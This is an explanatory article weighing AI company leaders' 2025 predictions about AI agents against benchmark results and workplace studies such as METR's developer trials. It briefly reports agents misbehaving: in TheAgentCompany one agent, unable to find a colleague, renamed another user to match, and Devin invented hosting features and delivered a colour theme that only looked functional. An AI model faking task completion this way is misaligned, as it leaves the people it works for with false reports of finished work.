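# The 2025 "year of agents" predictions by AI company leaders, and how AI agents performed

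## What the company leaders predicted

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes a goal from a person and carries out many steps towards it with software tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a program that runs code. If someone wants a table for four on Friday, a chatbot can only reply with text, such as a list of restaurants. An agent opens a booking site, looks for a free table, tries the next restaurant if the first is full, fills in the form and reports the time. This errand is trivial for a person, but the agent has to get a series of steps right, each depending on the one before, and an error can result in a wrong booking.

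In January 2025 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that agents might start working in companies that year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the rival system Claude, was already forecasting that in 2026 or 2027 AI would outdo Nobel Prize winners and work alone for days or weeks. Because Amodei's forecast concerned a later date and a much more capable system, a poor year for agents in 2025 would count directly against Altman's forecast but only indirectly against Amodei's.

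### One sentence in a blog post

Altman (2025) made his forecast in a single sentence of *Reflections*: "We believe that, in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the ..." The New Year post is mostly about OpenAI's first nine years and the days in 2023 when its board fired him.

Altman's sentence about agents has three hedges. "We believe" presents the claim as an opinion, "may" allows that it might not happen, and a handful of agents anywhere would satisfy "first". The quotation marks around "join the workforce" are Altman's own and mark the phrase as a figure of speech. The sentence looks deliberately guarded compared with the one just before it, in which Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident" it knew how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a human can).

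Taken literally, the forecast that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 could not turn out to be false. To check it, one has to drop the "may" and ask whether the predicted outcome happened, and the answer depends a good deal on which outcome one checks.

The weakest reading of the prediction is that some agents will do paid work somewhere. It would be true if even one company paid for an agent that completed tasks a person would otherwise have been paid to do. The word "first" supports this reading.

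The second half of Altman's sentence, about agents changing what companies produce, is harder to confirm. It requires evidence from inside firms, such as more working software each month or more customer requests settled, and some reason to think that the agents caused the change. Altman set no threshold for "materially" and did not say how many companies he meant, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the same figures bear out his prediction.

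To a reader without context, "join the workforce" suggests that a manager can assign an agent a project in marketing, accounting or law, as they would an employee, and get back finished work. Altman did not write this, and some evidence suggests he did not mean it. Axios reported in *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* that Altman had said on a podcast the year before that he thought about the share of tasks AI would do, rather than the share of jobs. But in the same article, Axios also wrote that an agent "could theoretically fully replace a human", so the strongest interpretation was public early in the year.

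One of these claims could be true while another is false. For example, if a few companies paid for coding agents (agents that write, run and correct computer programs) and got usable work from them, agents would be doing paid work, but that would not show that an agent can run a marketing campaign.

### From errands to "the year of AI agents"

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, told Axios at an event in Davos on January 21 that he thought 2025 was the year ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025) lists filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations as examples. "We're going to be able to do that, no question," Weil said.

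Weil's prediction was more modest than Altman's and more likely to come true. An agent that books tables saves a customer ten minutes but barely changes companies' output. Either prediction could therefore come true without the other, since a firm might get a lot of code out of agents that still cannot use a restaurant's website. Weil also had a particular reason to be confident, because two days later OpenAI released an early version of Operator, an agent that works in a web browser. In its newsletter on the launch, Axios (2025) described 2025 as "shaping up to be the year of the AI agent", but was unenthusiastic about the product, which so far offered "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries".

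Over seven weeks, the predictions grew from restaurant bookings to many agents working for each user. On March 11, at a conference in Las Vegas, Weil repeated that this was the year ChatGPT would start doing things in the real world, this time without an "I think", and added, "You can just have it go off and do a bunch of work." PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025) also reports that Weil looked forward to users counting how many agents they have out solving problems for them.

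Some news reports dropped the leaders' hedges. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) opens by saying Altman predicted that agents "will" join the workforce, though its photo caption keeps "may". VentureBeat ran the subheading "AI agents will join the workforce this year, Altman says" directly above his hedged original statement. Fortune (2025) kept the "may" in a report on Altman asking excited followers to lower their expectations. Axios first headlined Weil's appearance *OpenAI product chief says world is "on the verge" of AI agents* (2025), but within two days, by January 23, it was announcing the year of AI agents.

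That headline keeps Weil's framing of 2025 as the year for something, but leaves out what he said would happen. It replaces a claim that can be tested in an afternoon, "ChatGPT will fill out forms for you", with "the year of AI agents", which has no agreed meaning. The vaguer slogan is the version that lasted. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport's *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* cited Altman's sentence, Weil's remarks and the Axios headline, and called Altman's sentence "a bold prediction" without commenting on the "may".

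OpenAI's managers did little to discourage the bolder version of the prediction. An Axios newsletter that said agents had been "the talk of 2025" quoted Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, making nearly the same promise Weil had made at Davos, but for a later date. She said that a year on, people could expect proactive assistants that run constantly in the background and get things done "across the web and the real world".

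### "A country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Amodei had set out a different and much higher target in an essay of October 2024. By "powerful AI", a term he preferred to AGI, Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, meant an AI model with all of these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, to the point of proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult programs from scratch.
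- It has every means of working that a person has who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
- It has no body, though it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
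- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

Amodei summarized the list as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A model must have every ability on the list to meet his definition, so one that proves new theorems but cannot handle a week of bookkeeping without supervision does not qualify. The agents Altman described correspond to the part about doing long tasks alone, and they could be useful to companies even if they fell far short of the rest.

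Amodei wrote in the essay that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take far longer, then set the question of timing aside to discuss the five to ten years after its arrival. He argued that even then, such AI would have to wait for experiments to run, for data to exist, and for laws and habits to change. His forecast concerns when a company could have this AI running on its computers, and gives little indication of how soon an ordinary office would look different.

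Amodei bases this prediction on scaling laws. In 2019 and 2020, when training a model cost $1,000 to $10,000, he and colleagues at OpenAI measured how performance rose as they added computing power and data. The gains were regular enough to extrapolate, and they forecast that the pattern would hold for models that cost millions or billions. Amodei argues that the same reasoning predicted today's systems and, carried forward a few more years, predicts the country of geniuses. The trend could stop, as he admits. Measured skills could also keep rising without producing a system that can work unsupervised for a week, and a scaling law for those skills does not by itself rule that out.

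By March 2025 Anthropic was using several versions of the date at once. It wrote on its website that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited this to Amodei's essay, although he had given 2026 as the earliest date, not the expected one. The page introduces a submission to the White House's science office, dated March 6, in which Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the submission's first page, the company also stated without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. The definition was slightly weaker too. The AI now had to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei's essay had described it as smarter than them, and the list of properties no longer included the millions of fast copies.

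Speaking in person that month, Amodei was more cautious than his company had been on its website. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he gave it "another two years, three years, maybe four years", which runs from March 2027 to March 2029. "I'm not sure of this," he added, and put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent". He did not say what the percentage covered, but it came right after the range of years and most naturally applies to that. He also said progress might stop within months, in which case people would laugh at him for ten years.

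The difference in wording affects when the forecast can be judged wrong. "We expect" gives a central estimate, while "as soon as" gives the early end of a range. A reader could call the forecast on Anthropic's web page a miss in spring 2027, but would have to wait until 2029 to judge Amodei's spoken answer, and even then he had allowed roughly a one in four chance of being wrong. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, told a congressional committee that June that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*), which could be true even if nobody had built it by then.

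In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it could also be much further off. He saw "a decent chance" that it would arrive within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would arrive within the next few. Besides citing the scaling laws, he now also argued that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so speeding up work on its own successors. Press coverage again made the prediction sound more certain. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two.

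A few weeks later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how the previous three years had compared with his expectations. Amodei said the technology had developed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is fair for a long-range forecast, but it is as long as the "one to two years" he gave for the country of geniuses in the same interview. He put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 90 percent.

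In June 2026, Amodei made his forecast conditional on the scaling laws. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if they hold "for only a year or two longer", which implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Over twenty months, his earliest date had moved from 2026 to about mid-2027, while his wording had changed from "could" to the more confident "likely".

By autumn Amodei was writing about how to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described AI as "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" and asked for legal limits on the pace. A slowdown would make the forecast harder to score, because powerful AI could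 arrive late even if the trend behind the forecast had held. As of December 2026, the forecast window of "late 2026 or early 2027" has only just opened.

### What the speakers stood to gain

All of these people had a commercial interest in their predictions. Altman wrote in the same post that OpenAI had not expected to need "such a crazy amount of capital", and investors are more willing to fund a company whose products are about to join the workforce. Weil was in charge of those products. Anthropic described itself to the White House as one of the ten most valuable private companies in the United States. In the submission containing its powerful AI forecast, it also urged the government to adopt AI across its offices and add 50 gigawatts of power for the industry. Anthropic had just released a coding agent when Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would soon write 90 percent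 of code. Quartz wrote that his January 2026 essay, despite its warnings, "also reads as a positioning statement".

Amodei had raised the problem himself in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that Anthropic had said little about AI's benefits partly to avoid looking like a propagandist, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns. A milder problem is sincere wishful thinking. At a 2025 conference run by AI Engineer, the developer known as swyx warned that people making predictions often confuse what they want with what will happen, and that calling 2025 the year of agents does not make it so.

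The company leaders stood to gain from their forecasts, which is a reason to check the forecasts but doesn't show that they were wrong. The leaders also saw new models months before anyone else, and some people with less at stake made stronger predictions. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Axios, without qualifying the claim with "may" or "first", that any job done solely in front of a computer would be "amenable to AI agents within the next 24 months".

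Anthropic's spending is mixed evidence of what its leaders believed. Patel asked Amodei why the company did not spend more aggressively if the country of geniuses was so near. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answered that he was confident in the technology but unsure how many years later the revenue would follow, and that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. A skeptic could take this as a sign that he did not quite trust his own date. But it also fits what he wrote in January in a footnote to the essay, that many of powerful AI's effects on society might come a few years after the technology itself.

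## How agents did in tests

Around the time of these forecasts, OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents built for computer use, which means operating ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic released an early version for developers in October 2024. OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025 and ChatGPT agent that July.

### Screenshot, click, screenshot

Claude's version works in a loop. The software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which interprets the screen and chooses an action. To click a button, the model counts how many pixels the cursor has to move. Then it clicks, receives a new screenshot and chooses again. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the company trained Claude to do this on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.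 Claude sometimes retried when it got stuck.

Claude was also slow and made many mistakes. It saw the screen as a series of still images, so it could miss a notification that appeared briefly between two of them. It also could not yet drag or zoom. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped one recording and lost the footage. During another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

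Anthropic used OSWorld to test how well Claude could operate a computer. OSWorld is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes 369 tasks in real desktop and web programs, each with a prepared starting state and a script that checks the result. People completed about 72% of the tasks. Claude completed 14.9%, roughly twice the score of the next-best system, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps.

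Operator used the same loop in a web browser and asked the user to take over or confirm at sensitive points, such as entering a password. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) gives the underlying model's OSWorld score as 38.1%, a little over half the human score. OpenAI also published results for a few everyday requests, each tried ten times, and these give a better idea of what a customer would have experienced:

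| Request | Successes in 10 tries |
|---|---|
| Put a shopping list into a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a playlist of popular 1990s songs | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular soda | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with hints on using the site | 8 |
| Find the same hall, without the hints | 3 |
| Find a townhouse in Seattle meeting several conditions | 3 |
| Type and format text in an unfamiliar editor | 4 |

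The two concert hall requests describe the same booking, but the more successful one gave an end time as well as a start time and suggested checking the site's filters. For a customer who did not know to add these details, the agent would usually have failed, and the customer could not have predicted this from its perfect record with playlists.

In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a stronger model, o3, and reported a score of 42.9% on OSWorld. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3*, OpenAI said the automatic grading hid part of the improvement and thought the full gain might be closer to 20 percentage points than five.

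ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a text-only browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as email and calendars. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) discusses eight benchmarks in its text, not including OSWorld. The clearest comparison with people is SpreadsheetBench, a test of editing real spreadsheets, where the agent scored 45.5% and humans scored 71.3%. On a test of professional tasks, expert judges rated the agent's output as equal to or better than a skilled person's about half the time. That result deserves less weight because OpenAI chose and ran the test itself.

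Newport describes a widely cited failure in which ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes trying, without success, to select a value from a drop-down list on a real estate website. A single session cannot show how common such failures were, but this one fits OpenAI's earlier statement that Operator tended to fall into trial and error on interfaces that were rare in its training.

### Devin's month at Answer.AI

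Programming looked easier for agents, since they can write code directly and run it to see whether it works. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched a coding agent called Devin. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" and wrote that it had completed real jobs from the freelance site Upwork. Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. This was a large improvement, but Devin still failed on about six in seven problems.

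A small team at the research company Answer.AI then spent a month giving Devin their own work. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results in 20 tasks. Early on, Devin successfully copied data from a Notion database into Google Sheets, guiding its user through the account settings, and built a planet tracker for a team member who gave all his instructions by phone.

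Devin later failed in several ways. It spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way the hosting service did not support, and made up features of the service. It got stuck reading the web pages' code when asked to collect an author's 25 most recent papers. It produced a color theme that appeared to work until someone changed it and found that the displayed colors were the defaults. One team member spent several hours on Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it themselves in about 90 minutes.

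The team was most bothered that they could not predict which tasks Devin would complete. It failed at tasks that resembled its early successes, so they could not tell which kinds of work to avoid giving it. The trial was small, and the people who chose the tasks also judged the results, so 15% is not a precise estimate of Devin's abilities. The result is still much less flattering than the launch, and the testers had hoped the product would work.

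Coding benchmark scores have since risen sharply. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench problems, using Anthropic's figures from June 2026. Cognition's 14% came from a different selection, but that explains little of the rise.

### From two-minute tasks to an afternoon's work

OSWorld scores also rose quickly, though early and late scores are not strictly comparable. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, reissued it as OSWorld-Verified after working through more than 300 pieces of feedback. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists Operator's original model at about 31% on the new version with up to 100 steps, below the 38.1% that OpenAI had published. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.9% in October 2025. In December, Simular's system scored 72.6%, just above the human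 score, by attempting each task ten times and picking the best attempt. A version limited to one attempt scored 66.0%.

By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks, and the leading system, which can also write code as it works, completed 90.2%. Agents now score clearly above humans on this test, even allowing for the human score coming from the original version of the tasks.

The tasks are short, however, and the median one takes a person about two minutes. In 2025 agents were often much slower, and *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that they could take tens of minutes on a task an expert would finish in a couple. Success on a two-minute task is also little evidence that an agent can work unsupervised for an afternoon.

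*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old company website. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the orders through email and bank records, and find employee details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user.

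Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains that this strict score counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and there are about 27 per task. With partial credit the same agent scored 54.8%, so it typically did much of a task but missed something. One missing receipt can get an expense claim rejected, which is a good reason to look at the strict score first. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* lists a later run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.34% of the tasks.

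### An office, freelance projects and a stopwatch

Other researchers tried to make tests that more closely resembled paid work. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulated a small software company with internal websites and a chat program in which language models played the colleagues. Agents were given 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, personnel and administration, with partial credit for intermediate steps. The best agent in the first round, in December 2024, fully completed 24% of the tasks, and the best in a 2025 update completed about 30%. When one agent could not find the person it needed in the chat program, it gave another user that person's name.

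The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti, Menghini and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields including architecture, video, 3D modeling and game development. The median project had taken a person about eleven and a half hours. Human judges compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects.

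This result is the year's best evidence against the strongest reading of "join the workforce", because agents were judged on whether a client would accept the finished job. But it dates from October 2025, and agents have improved so much on OSWorld since then that 2.5% is a poor guide to what they can do in December 2026. The projects were also heavily weighted towards design and media, so the result is weaker evidence about other work, such as office administration.

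METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measured progress in units of human time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each takes a skilled person. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour. The agent may finish the task in five minutes, and a one-hour horizon does not mean that it can work unsupervised for an hour.

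METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour. Its horizon at an 80% success rate, which would usually matter more to an employer, was only about 15 minutes. METR found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It estimated the horizon at nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and more than ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The latter estimate had a very wide margin of error because few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model properly.

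In the same year, the best agents completed over 60% of desktop tasks, 30% of simulated office tasks and 2.5% of freelance projects. The rates fell as the tasks got longer and the standard for success rose, from passing a script's check on desktop tasks to satisfying a client on freelance projects.

### Why long tasks are harder

Agents do worse on longer tasks partly because each added step is another chance to fail. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting every step right in a 20-step task. At 99% per step, the chance is about 82%. A small improvement in each step can therefore more than double the number of finished tasks, which helps explain how an agent can suddenly go from nearly useless to useful.

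The calculation can underestimate how often agents finish a task, because agents sometimes recover from errors and the errors are not fully independent. If the agent with 95% accuracy notices and repairs half its errors, its effective accuracy is 97.5% and it finishes about 60% of the time. Errors also cluster. Operator made a playlist in all ten attempts but found a suitable townhouse in only three of ten, which looks more like a difference between tasks than an equal chance of error at every click. When errors are concentrated in a few attempts, more of the other attempts are error-free, so the overall success rate is higher than the calculation predicts.

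Still, the calculation shows how demanding long tasks are. Leading agents take more than 300 steps on a typical *OSWorld 2.0* task. Under the simple assumptions, an agent would need to get about 99.5% of its steps right to complete 20.6% of tasks. This fits with how *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents fail: they forget a stated condition, miss a message, guess when they should ask, or skip the final check, and seldom fail at clicking or coding. They spend less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors, so doing more of this may improve their results a good deal.

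### What a score leaves out

Benchmark scores are more reliable for comparing agents than for measuring how well a single agent performs. The rise in OSWorld scores is strong evidence that agents improved, because the agents attempted the same tasks under the same rule. But some of the recorded failures are wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In most of these cases, the agent had done the task and the automatic check rejected its answer. In the rest, the task was broken. For example, one OSWorld task required reading the battery level of a machine that had no battery information.

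On OSWorld, 14% of the recorded failures were really successes. If that rate held for an agent scoring 60%, its true score would be about 5.6 points higher. But Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not estimate how often benchmarks record failures as successes, and the two kinds of error might partly cancel out.

A harder problem is that benchmarks can leave out tasks that are difficult to grade. *OSWorld 2.0* was designed with unusual care and includes simulated users to question and messages that arrive mid-task. But when a task had too many acceptable answers to check reliably, its instructions were tightened or it was dropped. This is sensible test design, but it removes much of what makes office work difficult. A manager who asks for "something on the competitors by Thursday" has not decided what a right answer would be, and part of the employee's job is to find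 out. METR's tasks are also clearly specified, and its separate trial with developers working on their own projects gave less encouraging results about AI's usefulness.

Scores also leave out the time spent checking an agent's work. Suppose a job takes a person an hour, checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, and the person redoes the job whenever the agent has failed. An agent that succeeds half the time cuts the average to 45 minutes. One that succeeds 15% of the time, as Devin did at Answer.AI, raises it to 66 minutes, so the employer would do better without it. To break even, an agent must succeed 25% of the time if checking takes 15 minutes, and 50% if it takes half an hour. This assumes that the check catches every error, but Devin's faulty color theme nearly passed.

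## Agents in real work

Agents spread first in programming, which is also the easiest kind of work to check. Programmers record every change to a shared program, so a company can count how much of its code came from AI. Amodei's most specific short-term forecast was about that amount.

### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all" of it. The deadline for the first forecast was September 2025. The second, for March 2026, is hard to prove wrong because he said only that it "may" happen.

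Amodei expected that programmers would still be needed by then to decide what a program should do, settle the overall design, fit it to other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He thought AI would make them more productive as long as people had to do that work, but he expected AI to eventually take it over too.

He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant the whole software industry, the forecast failed. After the six months were up, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* cited figures for the share of code written by AI: more than 25% at Google and 20% to 30% at Microsoft. Both figures were old (Google's was from November 2024 and Microsoft's from April 2025), but the shares would have had to roughly triple by September to reach 90%.

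Read charitably, Amodei's prediction was about Anthropic's own code. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was the case "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt concluded that the prediction had not come true even at Anthropic. He estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into a project's shared program, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share would be closer to 90% if it included scripts that were run once and discarded. Greenblatt based his estimate on public remarks and private conversations with employees, and he asked Anthropic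 to publish a proper figure. He guessed that merged code would reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, nine to fifteen months after the forecast.

That guess looks about right. In July, METR (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its Mythos model had increased the company's merged lines of code eightfold. If Anthropic's engineers wrote no more by hand than before, they wrote at most an eighth of the new total, and AI wrote at least 87.5%. So Amodei's forecast probably came true at his own company, some months late.

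### What a share of code measures

If AI writes 90% of an engineer's code, productivity rises less than tenfold, because engineers also spend time on meetings, design, reviewing other people's changes and working out what the customer wants. If writing code takes up 40% of the week and AI does 90% of it without taking any of the engineer's time, the engineer saves 36% of the week and can do about 1.6 times as much work.

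AI also makes code easier to produce, so people ask for more of it. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 900 lines for a chart that nobody would otherwise have bothered to make, AI's share of the code is 90%, but the only extra output is the chart.

Greenblatt guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code. One reader of his post objected that engineers at a good company are still responsible for the code they merge, so it cannot be mostly junk, and that a gain of less than fourfold would be surprising. The point about quality is fair, but by the arithmetic above, engineers would have to spend about 83% of their week writing code to get a fourfold gain, unless AI also speeds up their other work. Agents do help with some of that work, such as finding bugs, so the real gain could exceed 1.6-fold.

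OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) similarly describes the amount of code the company's researchers produce as easy to gather but "hard to interpret". Anthropic now also publishes an index that weights each task by the human working time it represents. By that measure, tasks where Claude did most of the work from a broad request, under human supervision, made up 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a weakness. Even so, the gap between roughly nine-tenths of the code and a quarter of the work is about what one would expect if writing code were only part of the job.

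### Developers who thought they were faster

To measure productivity directly, METR timed software developers working with and without AI between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they used it, most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

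Because the developers described each task before the toss, AI could not inflate the results by producing longer code or by splitting one job into several. The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. For a task of two hours, the predictions and the result work out like this:

| | S | Time with AI allowed |
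|---|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | −39% | 1 h 13 min |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | −38% | 1 h 14 min |
| Developers' prediction | −24% | 1 h 31 min |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1 h 36 min |
| Measured result | +19% | 2 h 23 min |

AI slowed the developers down, and after months of using it they still believed it had sped them up.

The slowdown is easy to overstate. With 16 developers, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew them very well, so AI could add less than it would for a newcomer or on a new project. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues wrote that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail in this one.

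The finding that developers misjudged their own speed has held up better. The gap of 39 percentage points between their perceived and measured change in speed is a good reason to distrust any company's survey of how much faster its staff feel. METR (2026) published its own such survey in May. The median worker reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew the trial's results.

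METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on time.

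Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they would not want to do by hand. One told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. AI saves the most time on such tasks, so the trial probably understated the gain. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder, and developers who did something else while an agent worked could not easily say how long a task had taken them. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

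In this follow-up, the estimate for the original developers changed from 19% slower to 18% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, misreports the estimate as "essentially unchanged", which is true only of its size.

By November METR was trying a study design in which nobody had to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from changing models, though on a single task with a clear score.

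### Half a million lines in eleven days

By the middle of 2026, agents were finishing programming jobs that no company would have given them in 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported the old version's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days.

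The line count is more informative than usual here because the program already existed, so the size of the job was known. Ports also suit agents unusually well because the old program settles most questions about what the new one should do. An agent can compare the two and correct its mistakes, which it can't do when a manager has only a rough idea for a product. Still, the agent did far better than Devin did during its month at Answer.AI eighteen months earlier.

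Results across a mix of research tasks are less impressive. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

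In November OpenAI published figures for tasks that agents completed with no help, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main ones:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learned to avoid tasks the agents were likely to fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

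These figures are also a useful check on the tests. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of more than ten hours on METR's tasks. Eight months later, agents at OpenAI completed slightly under half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The comparison is rough, since the models come from different companies and METR's estimate was very uncertain. But one would expect agents to do worse on real work if real requests are vaguer than test tasks and depend more on things that only colleagues know.

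OpenAI's researchers appear to value agents highly. According to The Rundown AI, the median researcher's agent use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and the METR trial gives reason to doubt users' impressions of how much agents help them. In interviews, researchers still complained about agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop".

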